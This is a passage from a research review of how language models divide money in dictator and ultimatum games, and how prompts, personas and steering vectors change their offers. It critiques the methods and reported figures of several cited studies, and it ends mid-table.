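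By this measure, models that played for themselves against another AI gave up between 8% (GPT-5 mini) and 96% (Llama 3.3 70B) of what they could have earned. Gu's five products gave up between 25% and 63%.

DeepSeek-R1 gave up 100% when it advised a human who was playing against an AI. It recommended offering about 10%. When it was the AI responding to a human, the lowest offer it would accept was between 13% and 27%, depending on the size of the pot. If both sides had relied on this model, they would usually have failed to agree.

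GPT-5 mini lost 96% in the same situation, but only because most of its offers were just below the minimum it would accept itself, which averaged less than 1% of the pot. With 10 dollars at stake, offering 10 cents more would have avoided almost all of the loss.

The assumption about humans is also crude, because people differ in the lowest offer they will accept. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, the best possible offer in a 100 dollar game earns the proposer 60 dollars on average. A proposer who offers half earns 50, and so gives up a sixth of what they could realistically earn rather than a third.

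Bin Tareaf tested whether models acting as responders consider what they would get by rejecting an offer. The models faced fixed offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100, first under the usual rules and then under a rule that gave the responder 40 points for rejecting. Under the second rule, a responder who wants points should reject any offer below 40. Of the twelve models, only a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did this reliably, and it was the only one trained to reason. A model can make humanlike offers without understanding the incentives. Qwen2.5-14B's offers closely matched the human average, but under the second rule it lowered the minimum it would accept from 33 points to 10, even though rejecting would have given it 40.

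### When the other player cannot refuse

Many models split the money equally in the dictator game, even though the recipient can't reject the split. Einwiller and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each one ten times. For most models, the typical answer was 50–50, and Cook and colleagues also found near-equal splits at baseline. When models departed from an equal split, they usually gave away more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, while Qwen was more likely to keep it. People give 28% on average, and none of the twelve models Bin Tareaf tested reliably came within 5 percentage points of that.

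A model may split money equally because it dislikes inequality or because an equal split is a focal point. Doubling every dollar the dictator gives away can separate these explanations. If Ann, the dictator, has 100 dollars, she would equalize payoffs by giving Ben a third of it, which leaves each of them with about 67 dollars. A model that still gave half would not be trying to equalize payoffs.

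In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games. They adapted the instructions from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, in which Indian villagers offered an average of 19% of pots ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees. They kept those pots and added one of 200,000 rupees, which the averages in the table leave out.

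| Model | Average ultimatum offer | More generous in which game? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Ultimatum |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Ultimatum |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | Dictator |
| GPT-4o | 34% | Dictator |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Ultimatum, except with the largest pot |
| GPT-4 | 23% | Dictator |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Ultimatum |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | Dictator |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Ultimatum |
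| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | Dictator |

Half of the models gave more when the other player could not refuse the offer than when they could. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models do not understand the difference between the games.

Another possible explanation for the lower offers in the ultimatum game is that its prompt contained a stronger argument for making them. Andersen and colleagues had designed their instructions to produce low offers so that they could observe how people respond to such offers. The ultimatum prompt explains at length that a responder who wants money will accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. The dictator prompt makes a similar point more briefly.

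These figures are therefore not a neutral baseline. Every prompt also began with an instruction to respond as if human. Even so, the models' responses to the same text differed greatly.

The villagers offered a smaller share when the pot was larger, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that offered a steadily smaller share as the pot grew. Nine of the ten models offered less if the prompt said they already had 493 rupees, although prior earnings had made no significant difference to the villagers' offers.

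### Why one neutral prompt is not enough

Polachek and colleagues also tested the ultimatum prompt with the sentence "Respond as if you are human" added near the end. The prompt already said almost exactly this at the beginning, but repeating it raised the offers of seven models, though not those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these seven were already offering at least as much as the villagers, so the added sentence did not generally make them more realistic.

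Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin". They also tested eight system prompts. Short ones such as "You are an assistant." usually made little difference, but some of the long prompts that companies use for their chatbots had a large effect. DeepSeek's system prompt made the DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models more generous, and Grok's did the same for Gemini and GPT. Claude's had little effect on any model. (The paper lists Llama both among the models that changed and among those that did not.) The same model may therefore divide money differently in a company's chatbot than in a study that leaves out the company's prompt.

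In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games and decision problems, changing the story and style but not the payoffs. For each game, they used a model's choices under some of the descriptions to fit a formula that predicted its choices from the payoffs. They then compared the formula's predictions for a new description with those of a formula fitted directly to that description.

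On this scale, 0 means that the two formulas predict equally well in every respect, and 1 is the largest possible difference. The average was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, but 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for the dictator game. The models were GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two versions of Llama 3.1. Asking them to reason step by step reduced the differences on average, but increased them in the ultimatum game. These results show that a model's behavior under one description is a poor guide to its behavior under another, especially in games about sharing. The scale doesn't measure differences in dollars, so two formulas can score high even if their predictions are only slightly apart.

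Suppose a model gives away 50 dollars out of 100 after a neutral prompt and 30 after a prompt that begins "You are a selfish person." If ten neutral wordings would have produced gifts of anywhere from 25 to 60 dollars, much of the 20-dollar difference could come from rewording the prompt rather than from the selfish persona. Running the same two prompts a thousand times would measure the effect of those two texts more precisely, but it would not separate the effect of the persona from the effect of rewording.

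A better design tests all ten neutral wordings with and without the persona. If adding the persona lowers the gift in all ten cases, the persona is probably responsible, but if the gift falls in five and rises in five, the persona has no consistent effect. The researcher could also test an irrelevant sentence of similar length in place of the persona, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect.

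In cooperation and coordination games, Bin Tareaf found that changing a prompt's content, such as using a different persona or moral language, had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changing its presentation, such as putting the persona in a table, had one in only 8 of 71. This suggests that prompt effects are not mostly noise. But presentation occasionally had a very large effect. Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the prompt listed the same two actions in the opposite order.

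### Does the fairness come from pretraining or later training?

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which researchers often call alignment. Most people use models that have been through both stages. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that alignment causes the very generous offers, but they did not test any base models.

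Having the base and aligned versions of the same model divide money would directly test whether alignment changes how they divide it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 such pairs, but tested how well they predict people's choices rather than what they would offer. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing a division, and the money lost value with each round. The researchers gave each model the conversation so far and measured the probability it assigned to the human accepting.

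The base version predicted better in 75 pairs and the aligned version in 4, excluding pairs in which neither version predicted well or either one gave unusable answers. In the first round, the aligned version won 61 to 32, but from the second round onward the base version won 82 to 4. Telling the models to adopt a fair or selfish persona did not remove base models' advantage in bargaining and price negotiation.

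Shapira and colleagues argue that aligned models predict that people will behave in ways others approve of. These predictions are fairly accurate for a first offer, before the players have any history, but less accurate later, when people reciprocate or retaliate. If they are right, aligned models might also make more conventional offers themselves, though predicting a choice is a different task from making one. The experiment suggests that models learn a good deal in pretraining about which offers people accept, since base models predict this well.

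Alignment cannot fully explain generous offers, because GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 also went through later training yet offered very little in some of these experiments. Training a model to reason might make it more selfish, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, offered 38% even after reading instructions that argued for the minimum.

### Newer models

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, are the newest models named in these studies of average offers. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested some later models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its economic games mainly measure how well models predict and imitate people. General-purpose models were fairly good at predicting the average person but underestimated how much people differ. None of these studies shows how models released in late 2026 divide money by default.

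Results from older models may not carry over to newer ones. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested a related game in which players take turns deciding whether to end the game and take 75% of the pot, leaving 25% for the other player. In one version, they split the pot equally if nobody takes it. GPT-5.1 always passed in this version, while GPT-5.4 Nano took the larger share on most of its turns. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have made its newer models less sycophantic, although Nano's smaller size could also explain the difference. Researchers who test a persona on a new model therefore also need to measure how that model plays without one.

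## Persona and fairness prompts when the other side cannot refuse

Prompts that name a value, such as selfishness or altruism, can change the share a model gives away in the dictator game by about 40 percentage points. Prompts that describe a person's age, job and home town usually have much less effect. The dictator game suits this comparison because the recipient cannot refuse, so the model doesn't have to predict which offers the recipient would accept.

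### Roles that name a value

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 five kinds of role, each in three versions: altruistic, cooperative, competitive, selfish, and a control with no particular values. One altruistic version began "You are a selfless philanthropist" and one selfish version began "You are a shrewd businessperson", while the control versions included "You are a helpful assistant." and a blank one. The model then decided how many of 4 dollars to give a partner. They used three releases of GPT-3.5 and randomly varied details such as capital letters and the order of the options, so the results do not depend on one exact wording.

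| Role | Average share given |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% |
| Cooperative | 38% |
| Control | 18% |
| Selfish | 5% |
| Competitive | 3% |

Most answers were either nothing or 2 dollars, so the roles mainly changed how often the model split the money equally. The altruistic roles did not give significantly more than the cooperative ones. They usually gave exactly half, although a selfless philanthropist might give everything. One reason may be that the instructions for every role included the sentence "The object is to earn money for yourself." Another may be that one of the three altruists was an environmentalist devoted to protecting the planet, which has little to do with giving money to an investment partner. The instructions also told the model to make decisions consistent with its role, which probably made the differences between roles larger.

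The standard dictator game divides a fixed pot, so it cannot show whether a player cares about the total payoff. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) uses choices from a 2002 experiment by Charness and Rabin, in which a dictator chooses between two allocations whose totals may differ. Horton first tried this on GPT-3 in 2023, when, according to Phelps and Russell, personas worked only on the newer versions of the model. The 2026 paper uses GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model.

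The three personas were "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" and "You only care about your own payoff". Three of the six choices are enough to tell the personas apart. The table lists the recipient's payoff first and the dictator's second.

| First option | Second option | People who chose the first | Fairness persona should choose | Total-payoff persona should choose | Selfish persona should choose |
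|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 600 | 700, 500 | 67% | Second | Second | First |
| 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 52% | First | Second | First |
| 800, 200 | 0, 0 | 100% | Second | First | First |

Each model made every choice 100 times with each persona and followed the persona almost perfectly. The main exception was the last choice, where DeepSeek and Llama did not pick the equal outcome when told to care only about fairness. Taken literally, that persona requires the dictator to destroy 1,000 units so that both players get nothing, which none of the people in the original experiment did. The two models may have interpreted "fairness" as most people would.

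Without a persona, Llama tended to be selfish and the other three models tended to maximize the total. None of them resembled the human participants, who disagreed with one another on most of the choices. Horton and colleagues therefore looked, for each model, for the mixture of personas that best matched the human results. The selfish persona got 51% to 56% of the weight in all four mixtures, and the persona that cared about the total got most or all of the rest. The fairness persona got zero weight in three of them. They then used these mixtures to predict how people had played a different set of games, in which the first player could either take a fixed allocation or leave the choice to the second. The average squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for the models without personas.

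### Demographic and personality personas

In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) tested personas that do not mention a value. Each one combined nine randomly chosen facts, such as age, income and occupation, with one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. Each type has four letters, one of which is F for people who decide by feeling or T for people who decide by thinking. The recipient also varied between a friend, a stranger, and a stranger whom the dictator would meet afterwards, and in some games the dictator could take money as well as give it.

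Ten models played 10,000 games each, and Ma later added a version of DeepSeek-R1. Ma analyzed only the games in which the model had correctly worked out both players' payoffs. That kept 96% of the games for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% for Qwen2.5 7B, so there was much less data for the weakest models.

For each model, Ma estimated whether a factor raised or lowered giving and compared the direction with the one found in studies of people. Those studies found a clear direction for twelve factors, which the table groups into three kinds. A match means the factor had a statistically significant effect on the model in the same direction as in people.

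| Kind of factor | Factors | Matches across 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Age, education, sex, marriage | 14 of 44 |
| Personality | The four Myers–Briggs letters | 24 of 44 |
| Situation | Friend, later meeting, option to take, size of the stake | 30 of 44 |

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 had the most matches, with ten each. GPT-4o had two, both for the situation. None of the demographic or personality factors in the comparison significantly affected its gifts. Ma suggests that developers' efforts to remove stereotypes from their models could explain the lack of effect. If so, a model whose gifts don't vary with the dictator's sex may be working as its developers intended.

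The effect of a persona also varied by model. A higher household income made the persona more generous in five models and less generous in Qwen2.5 72B. Most models' gifts clustered at zero and one half, whereas people's gifts are more spread out. Ma concludes that giving a model a human identity is not enough to make it behave like a human. These comparisons show whether a persona raises or lowers gifts, but not by how much.

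### Baseline offers in the Federal Reserve study

Cook and colleagues measured how much personas change the choices of open-weight models. For a baseline, they first wrote the game in three ways. In the first-person version, the model and the user divide a pot "between us". In the third-person version, the prompt describes Player A and Player B, then assigns the model the role of Player A. In the advisor version, the model helps Player A, and the prompt adds that Player A wants as many points as possible.

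The table shows the average offers implied by the regressions when the prompt did not ask for reasons. The size of the pot made almost no difference.

| Model | First person | Third person | Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 54% | 45% | 52% |
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 49% | 49% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 45% | 1% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 44% | 30% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 47% | 35% |
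| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 51% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16% | 44% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the ten models offered close to half in the third-person version, but only four did in the first-person version. Some models' average offers fell between nothing and half because they sometimes offered nothing and sometimes offered half.

Cook and colleagues suggest that training models to please users could make them choose fair-looking divisions. If models were only trying to please the user, they should offer most in the first-person version, where the user receives the money. But five of the ten models offered slightly or noticeably less in that version than in the third-person one, and only Phi 4 and Maverick offered much more.

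The advisor version resembles a value persona because it names a goal. It reduced the share that Llama 4 Scout and both Mistral Small models recommended giving to almost nothing. Phi 4, OLMo 2 and Mistral v0.3 still recommended giving about half, even though Player A's stated goal in the prompt was to get as many points as possible and Player A would have lost nothing from a refusal.

The pie game, in which the other player picks a pile, helps test whether these models understood the rules. Even a selfish player should divide the money equally, and all eight models that Cook and colleagues tested did so, at least roughly. This is good evidence that Gemma understood the difference between the games, since it offered half in this one and nothing in the other. It is little evidence that OLMo 2 did, because a model that always answers "half" would also pass.

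### Estimated inequality aversion

Cook and colleagues used the offers to estimate how strongly each model dislikes inequality. If p is the share offered, the value of an offer to the dictator is

v = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0)

This is the Fehr–Schmidt formula with α and β swapped, so α is the dislike of being ahead and β is the dislike of being behind. The paper reports its estimates as natural logarithms, so readers must convert them before using them.

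Any α above one half predicts an equal split. Eight of the nine models with estimates are above it, counting Phi 4 at about 1.5, which is e raised to its reported α of 0.394. The exception is Llama 4 Maverick, whose α of about 0.17 predicts that it will keep everything. Gemma has no estimate because it always offered zero.

An α of 1.5 is surprisingly high, since Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values of 1 or more, at which a player would throw money away just to reduce a lead. But Phi 4 never had the option of throwing money away, and its choices do not determine α exactly. The statistical model has a third parameter, λ, for the randomness of the answers. All three have to be estimated from just two rates, which are how quickly offers become rarer as they fall below one half and as they rise above it. The reported values for Phi 4 are α = 1.5, β = 1.8 and λ = 0.31, but α = 0.8, β = 0.24 and λ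 = 0.1 would predict almost exactly the same offers.

The comparison with people also probably matches opposite parameters. Cook and colleagues quote a 2022 meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, which gives ln(α) as −0.86 and ln(β) as −0.71, so α is about 0.42 and β about 0.49. The meta-analysis covers estimates of the standard model, in which α is the dislike of being behind. Cook and colleagues use the two letters the other way round, and they do not mention swapping the meta-analysis's letters to match. If they did not swap them, Phi 4's α should be compared with 0.49 rather than 0.42.

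This mistake would not change the conclusion for Phi 4. As long as β is not negative, every set of values that fits its offers equally well has an α of at least about 0.7, which is higher than either human figure. Phi 4's offers do suggest a stronger aversion to being ahead than the average person's, but it would be wrong to call it three times as strong.

### Sixty invented Americans

Cook and colleagues then added personas. They chose 60 profiles from NVIDIA's collection, including one of a secretary named Kayla, and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. They varied where the profile appeared and how the prompt told the model to adopt it.

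In Gemma 3, the persona and its position in the prompt together explained 65% of the variation in offers. In the other six models, they explained between 1% and 6%. For example, if a model's offers typically differ from its average by 15 percentage points and personas explain 4% of the variation, the average offer for a typical persona is only about 3 points from the overall average.

Gemma's result also needs some care, because just moving the profile between the system prompt and the user prompt changed its offers by about 18 points. When Cook and colleagues analyzed the two positions separately, the persona's traits explained 70% of the variation with the profile in the system prompt and 50% in the user prompt. Gemma was most sensitive to the persona's college major, place of residence and apparent tolerance for risk.

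Without a persona, Gemma offered nothing, and its responses cited "rational self-interest". With a persona, it usually offered something, though often less than other models. Gemma may play the textbook rational player by default and switch roles when given almost any description of a person. The other models already divided the money more like a fair-minded person would, so a persona had less to change.

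Personas changed the other models' explanations more than their offers. Mistral Small 3.1 played Kathleen, an accountant with a graduate degree, and offered 45%, writing that as an experienced accountant it valued "fairness and balance". The model offered about the same share when it played Player A, who had no profession, so a reader who saw only Kathleen's explanation might wrongly attribute the offer to her profession.

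### The same payoffs as a currency trade

Changing the story around the game had a larger effect than most personas did. In one version, a trader can offer foreign currency to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells it at the full market price. The payoffs are the same as in Cook and colleagues' dictator game, since each percentage point of discount costs the trader one percent of the market price and a refusal costs the trader nothing.

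Most offers moved toward zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. Effects were less consistent in other stories, such as one where a landlord considers reducing a tenant's rent and another where the user wants to sell leftover yen to an acquaintance. The table again shows average offers when the prompt did not ask for reasons.

| Model | Dictator game, advisor version | Landlord | Leftover yen |
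|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 22% | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 26% | 13% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 13% | 0% |

Phi 4 recommended selling the yen at about half price, and Gemma became more generous as a landlord than in the original game. It made no difference whether the yen buyer was an acquaintance or the user's best friend.

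Cook and colleagues describe the models' fairness as fragile because a new story can remove it. But the new stories also change what would be fair. In the original game, two players divide a pot that neither of them earned. In the trading story, the trader already owns the currency, and hardly anyone would think a bank deserves half of it. A person can consistently share a windfall equally and sell currency at the market price. The model in the trading story is also advising on someone else's decision, and that change alone brought three models' offers close to zero in the original game.

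### Do models recognize the experiment?

Another explanation Cook and colleagues give for the effect of the trading story is that it stops models from drawing on training data about dictator and ultimatum games. The models often mentioned research on these games when explaining their offers. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% with "insights in game theory where offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted".

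This is true of the ultimatum game, but Phi 4 was playing a game in which it would keep everything if the other player refused. Gemma made a similar mistake while offering almost nothing. It wrote that it was betting the other player would "accept something rather than nothing". Both models seem to have recognized a famous experiment and applied the lesson of the wrong one. (Their explanations may not reflect what actually produced the offers, of course.)

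Recognizing the dictator game cannot by itself explain how much a model gives, because the literature includes both the theoretical prediction that a self-interested dictator keeps everything and experiments in which many people share. Training on a study also doesn't mean that a model will reproduce its results. Horton and colleagues think that Charness and Rabin's paper was almost certainly in the training data of all four models, yet without personas none of them chose as the participants had.

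Value personas also seem to work when the scenario is unfamiliar. In another experiment, Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge whether a shop's price increase was fair, using personas ranging from socialist to libertarian. They then had GPT-4 write ten new scenarios, and ten more designed to make the personas answer differently. The left-leaning personas still never rated the increases as fairer than the right-leaning ones did.

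A clean test of whether a model recognizes the game would change the story but keep the same reasons for sharing. Bin Tareaf comes close, using several versions of other games, including the ultimatum game. The first replaces the story and the names of the actions, the next also changes the numbers, and the last changes the payoffs so that the famous result no longer pays. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) changed only the story, in a game where players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. Calling this a community project made little difference. Llama 3.3 70B still contributed a lot and o1-mini much less.

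Players still have a reason to share in a community project but not in a currency trade. This may be why the community story changed the results so little and the currency story changed them so much, although the games and most of the models were also different. Some of the change could also come from sensitivity to wording. Cook and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations.

### Control vectors

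Cook and colleagues also changed offers without changing the prompt. A language model processes text in a series of steps, and its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. The researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "rationally optimizing" in the first and "fair and equitable" in the second. They subtracted the activity for the second prompt from the activity for the first to get a steering vector, which they call a control vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity should push the model toward self-interest, and subtracting it should push the model toward fairness. A coefficient sets the strength of the push.

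The vectors came entirely from the currency trade and were then tested in the original dictator game, with about 100 answers at each strength. Positive coefficients moved the offers of Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and OLMo 2 toward zero, and negative ones moved them toward half. Even Gemma began to make more equal offers at an extreme coefficient. The effect was much weaker in the currency trade itself, perhaps because the story had already pushed most offers close to zero.

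A vector from one story worked in another, which suggests that the models represent the contrast between fairness and self-interest in a way that does not depend entirely on the story. But the phrase "rationally optimizing" could also evoke the language of economics. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found a similar effect with an altruism vector. Steering a model away from altruism in the dictator game raised the use of the word "utility" from 0.2 to 1.5 times per answer.

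The coefficient also doesn't always change the offer gradually. When Cook and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' answers, small changes in the coefficient could cause large jumps in the offer. They show the results as curves without giving average changes, so it is hard to compare the vectors' effect with that of a persona.

### Why naming a value has more effect

In the dictator game, the only correct choice for a model told "You only care about your own payoff" is to keep everything. For a model told to be "fair", the obvious choice is an equal split, as long as the two players are in the same position. Kayla's profile does not favor any particular division, so a model that gives half both when playing Kayla and when playing Kathleen may be ignoring the profiles or making a reasonable guess about both.

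Ma's results fit this explanation. The personality letters matched the human pattern more often than the demographic facts did, and a letter that marks someone as deciding by feeling is closer to naming a value than a fact about marriage is. Facts about the situation matched the pattern most often, perhaps because people write a lot about how to treat friends and strangers.

However, this evidence comes from separate experiments, in which Phelps and Russell used GPT-3.5 and Cook and colleagues tested demographic profiles on newer and mostly smaller models. Cook and colleagues also wrote prompts that name a value, but they used them to build control vectors and did not report what the models offered when given only these prompts. Phelps and Russell's roles combine values with occupations, so some of the effect could come from the word "businessperson". *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism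 in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by changing a single word, describing the model as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker.

A direct comparison would give the same model four prompts: no persona, Kayla's profile, only the sentence "You are selfish", and a profile of a selfish Kayla. If the instruction to be selfish matters most, the selfish Kayla should give about as little as the selfish agent with no biography. If she gives noticeably more, other details in her profile, such as her warmth and Southern charm, are also affecting the decision.

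## Persona and fairness prompts when the other side can refuse

In the ultimatum game, the proposer may follow a fairness norm by offering half, or the responder may enforce it by rejecting offers well below half. Enforcement costs the responder money, since Ben must give up 20 dollars to punish Ann for trying to keep 80. But if Ann expects him to refuse, she will offer more even if she is selfish.

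Prompts about selfishness change proposers' offers a great deal, but their effect on responders is weaker and less consistent. One likely reason is that "selfish" is ambiguous for a responder. If Ann offers Ben 20 of 100 dollars, being selfish could mean accepting the money out of greed or refusing it out of spite so that Ann loses her 80.

### Fair and selfish copies of GPT-4

In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023), pairs of GPT-4 players divided 100 dollars in each of five rounds. One prompt told the model to act like a human with the features "payoff maximization, strategic thinking, fairness concern", and the other replaced "fairness concern" with "selfishness". Each pairing played 100 games.

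| Proposer | Responder | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | $28.60 | 5.0% |
| Selfish | Fair | $30.90 | 17.8% |
| Fair | Selfish | $38.80 | 0.6% |
| Fair | Fair | $40.30 | 4.4% |

Fair proposers offered about 10 dollars more than selfish ones, and fair responders rejected more often. Guo's regression implies that a fair responder needed an offer about 11 dollars higher than a selfish responder did to be equally likely to accept. The selfish proposers still offered around 30 dollars. This is close to a third of the pot, which is what a purely selfish proposer should offer if responders are like the population Fehr and Schmidt assumed.

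Most of the rejections were bargaining tactics. Across all 400 games, responders rejected two offers in the first round, 72 in the third and one in the last. In explaining each of the 72, they mentioned hoping for better offers later. The tactic worked, since selfish proposers raised their next offer by 5 to 6 dollars after a rejection and lowered it by 3 to 4 after an acceptance. In the last two rounds, responders accepted 322 offers of 30 dollars or less, and in about 80% of their explanations they mentioned that little time was left.

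The word "fairness" therefore made GPT-4 bargain harder, but there is almost no evidence that it would punish a low offer when it had nothing to gain. The instruction to maximize its payoff, which both versions received, may have discouraged such punishment.

Guo also used the two prompts in a five-round prisoner's dilemma. Two fair players cooperated 99% of the time, but this fell to 19% when one of them was selfish and to 9% when both were. After cooperating while the other player defected, a fair player cooperated again in the next round only about 2% of the time. Frequent cooperation thus required both players to have the fairness prompt, whereas in the ultimatum game a fair proposer was enough to keep rejections below 5%.

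### Seventeen models and five degrees of selfishness

In a one-shot game, players can't hope for better offers later. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, ran one with 17 open-weight models and a pot of 40 euros. The proposer chose between an equal split and an 80:20 split, which gave the proposer 32 euros and the responder 8. In separate runs, the models played the responder, deciding whether to accept or reject the 80:20 offer. The working paper *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) lists the models by name. They include several small versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and the largest has 20 billion parameters.

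The persona prompts used the "dark factor of personality", or D, a psychological measure of how far people pursue their own interests at others' expense. Level 1 described someone who rarely harms others and puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain. Level 3 described someone who balances their own interests with other people's. Level 5 described someone who is ruthless and might even enjoy other people's suffering.

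Each model made 2,000 decisions per level in each role. Making the answers more random for half of these decisions had almost no effect. The table shows averages across all 17 models. The acceptance rate at level 2 and the offer rate at level 4 follow from other figures in the paper.

| Selfishness level | Proposers who offered an equal split | Responders who accepted 8 of 40 euros |
|---|---|---|
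| 1 | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% |

All 17 models tended to propose the equal split less often when given a more selfish persona. People with higher D scores also proposed it less often, but their rate fell less steeply, from 90% in the lowest-scoring group to 34% in the highest. The comparison is loose because the people answered a questionnaire about themselves, while the models read a short description of a ruthless person.

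The selfish personas also chose well. An 80:20 offer gives the proposer 32 euros if accepted, compared with 20 for an equal split, so it earns more on average if responders accept it more than 62.5% of the time. Average acceptance was above 62.5% at every level.

Acceptance rose up to level 3 and then fell. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models resist the most selfish roles, but the wording of the prompts could also explain the pattern. At level 1, someone who values fairness has a reason to reject, although rejecting would cost the other player 32 euros. The level 3 prompt mentions justifying selfish actions "if they seem rational", and accepting 8 euros rather than nothing is rational. The level 5 persona is greedy, which favors accepting, but also enjoys others' suffering, which favors rejecting.

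Models also differed widely, which can't be seen from the averages. Five models accepted every offer at every persona level, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted only 20% of offers. Qwen 2.5 accepted much less often as its persona became more selfish, and some other models accepted more often. The persona's level alone explained 37% of the variation among proposers but only 4% among responders. Differences between models explained 42% of the variation among responders, and another 26% came from personas affecting different models in different ways. Personas therefore affect some models considerably as responders, but not in a consistent direction.

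Some of the smaller models may not have understood the task. The equal split was always option A in the prompt, so a model that tended to answer "A" would look fair. Overall, Gemma 3 1B chose the equal split 2% of the time and DeepSeek 1.5B chose it 94% of the time. Ferraz and colleagues rank DeepSeek 1.5B as the most humanlike model, but their scores conflict. One part of the paper gives its score for both roles combined as 0.89, while another gives the highest score of any model as 0.73.

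### Do selfish people reject more low offers or fewer?

The paper also contradicts itself about its human benchmark. Its introduction and its description of the human data say that people with higher D scores are more willing to accept an 80:20 split, but its literature review and results say they reject it more often.

In the original human experiment, people with higher D scores rejected the offer more often. Each increase of one standard deviation in D multiplied the odds of accepting by about 0.40. For example, if people with a certain score accept 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), people one standard deviation higher accept about 62% of the time (odds of 1.6 to 1).

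Ferraz and colleagues predicted that selfish personas would accept more often, "as observed in humans", but people do the reverse. Their acceptance rate was 76 percentage points lower in the highest-scoring group than in the lowest. Among the models, acceptance was 6.5 points higher at level 5 than at level 1. The paper is therefore right that the models fail to reproduce how people punish, even though it misstated how people behave.

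D measures a willingness to hurt others as well as greed, which may explain why selfish people turn down money. The ultimatum game cannot separate these motives, since a responder who retaliates also loses money. Ferraz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which responders could punish the proposer for free, and people with high D scores strongly tended to do so.

The benchmark has two weaknesses. Its participants were visitors to a website that offers free tests of dark personality traits, and they only imagined the 40 euros. Rejecting an offer lost them no money, so the experiment may exaggerate how often selfish people would reject a real one.

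### Explanations that changed more than choices

The models had to state a decision and then justify it in a sentence or two. Between level 1 and level 5, the share of justifications containing "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%, and the share containing "cooperation" fell from 62% to 0.2%. The share containing "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. The trends were similar in both roles, even though responders' average choices changed much less than proposers'.

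Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models understand the persona and reason from it, but that habits from training prevent them from acting on it. The evidence does not establish this, because the prompt asked for the decision before the justification. Unless a model had reasoned beforehand, its justification could not have influenced its choice. The model may have reused the persona's vocabulary to defend an answer it had already given.

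The same action can also fit several personas. A cooperative responder might accept 8 euros to avoid hurting the proposer, and a greedy one because 8 euros is better than nothing, so they should explain the same choice differently. A company that uses such agents should test what they accept, because their explanations may make a persona seem more effective than it is.

### Prompts that spell out what to do

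For five of the models, Ferraz and colleagues also wrote stronger prompts that explained what each level of selfishness meant for the role. The prompts told the fair responder that it felt compelled to respond to unfair treatment, "even if it costs you". They told the most selfish responder that it saw no value in costly punishment and that taking 8 euros was "objectively better" than taking nothing. They also told responders that this was their only chance to punish the proposer's greed.

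The table shows how the persona's selfishness correlated with offering the equal split or accepting the 80:20 offer. A negative number means more selfish agents did so less often.

| Role | Original prompts | Stronger prompts |
|---|---|---|
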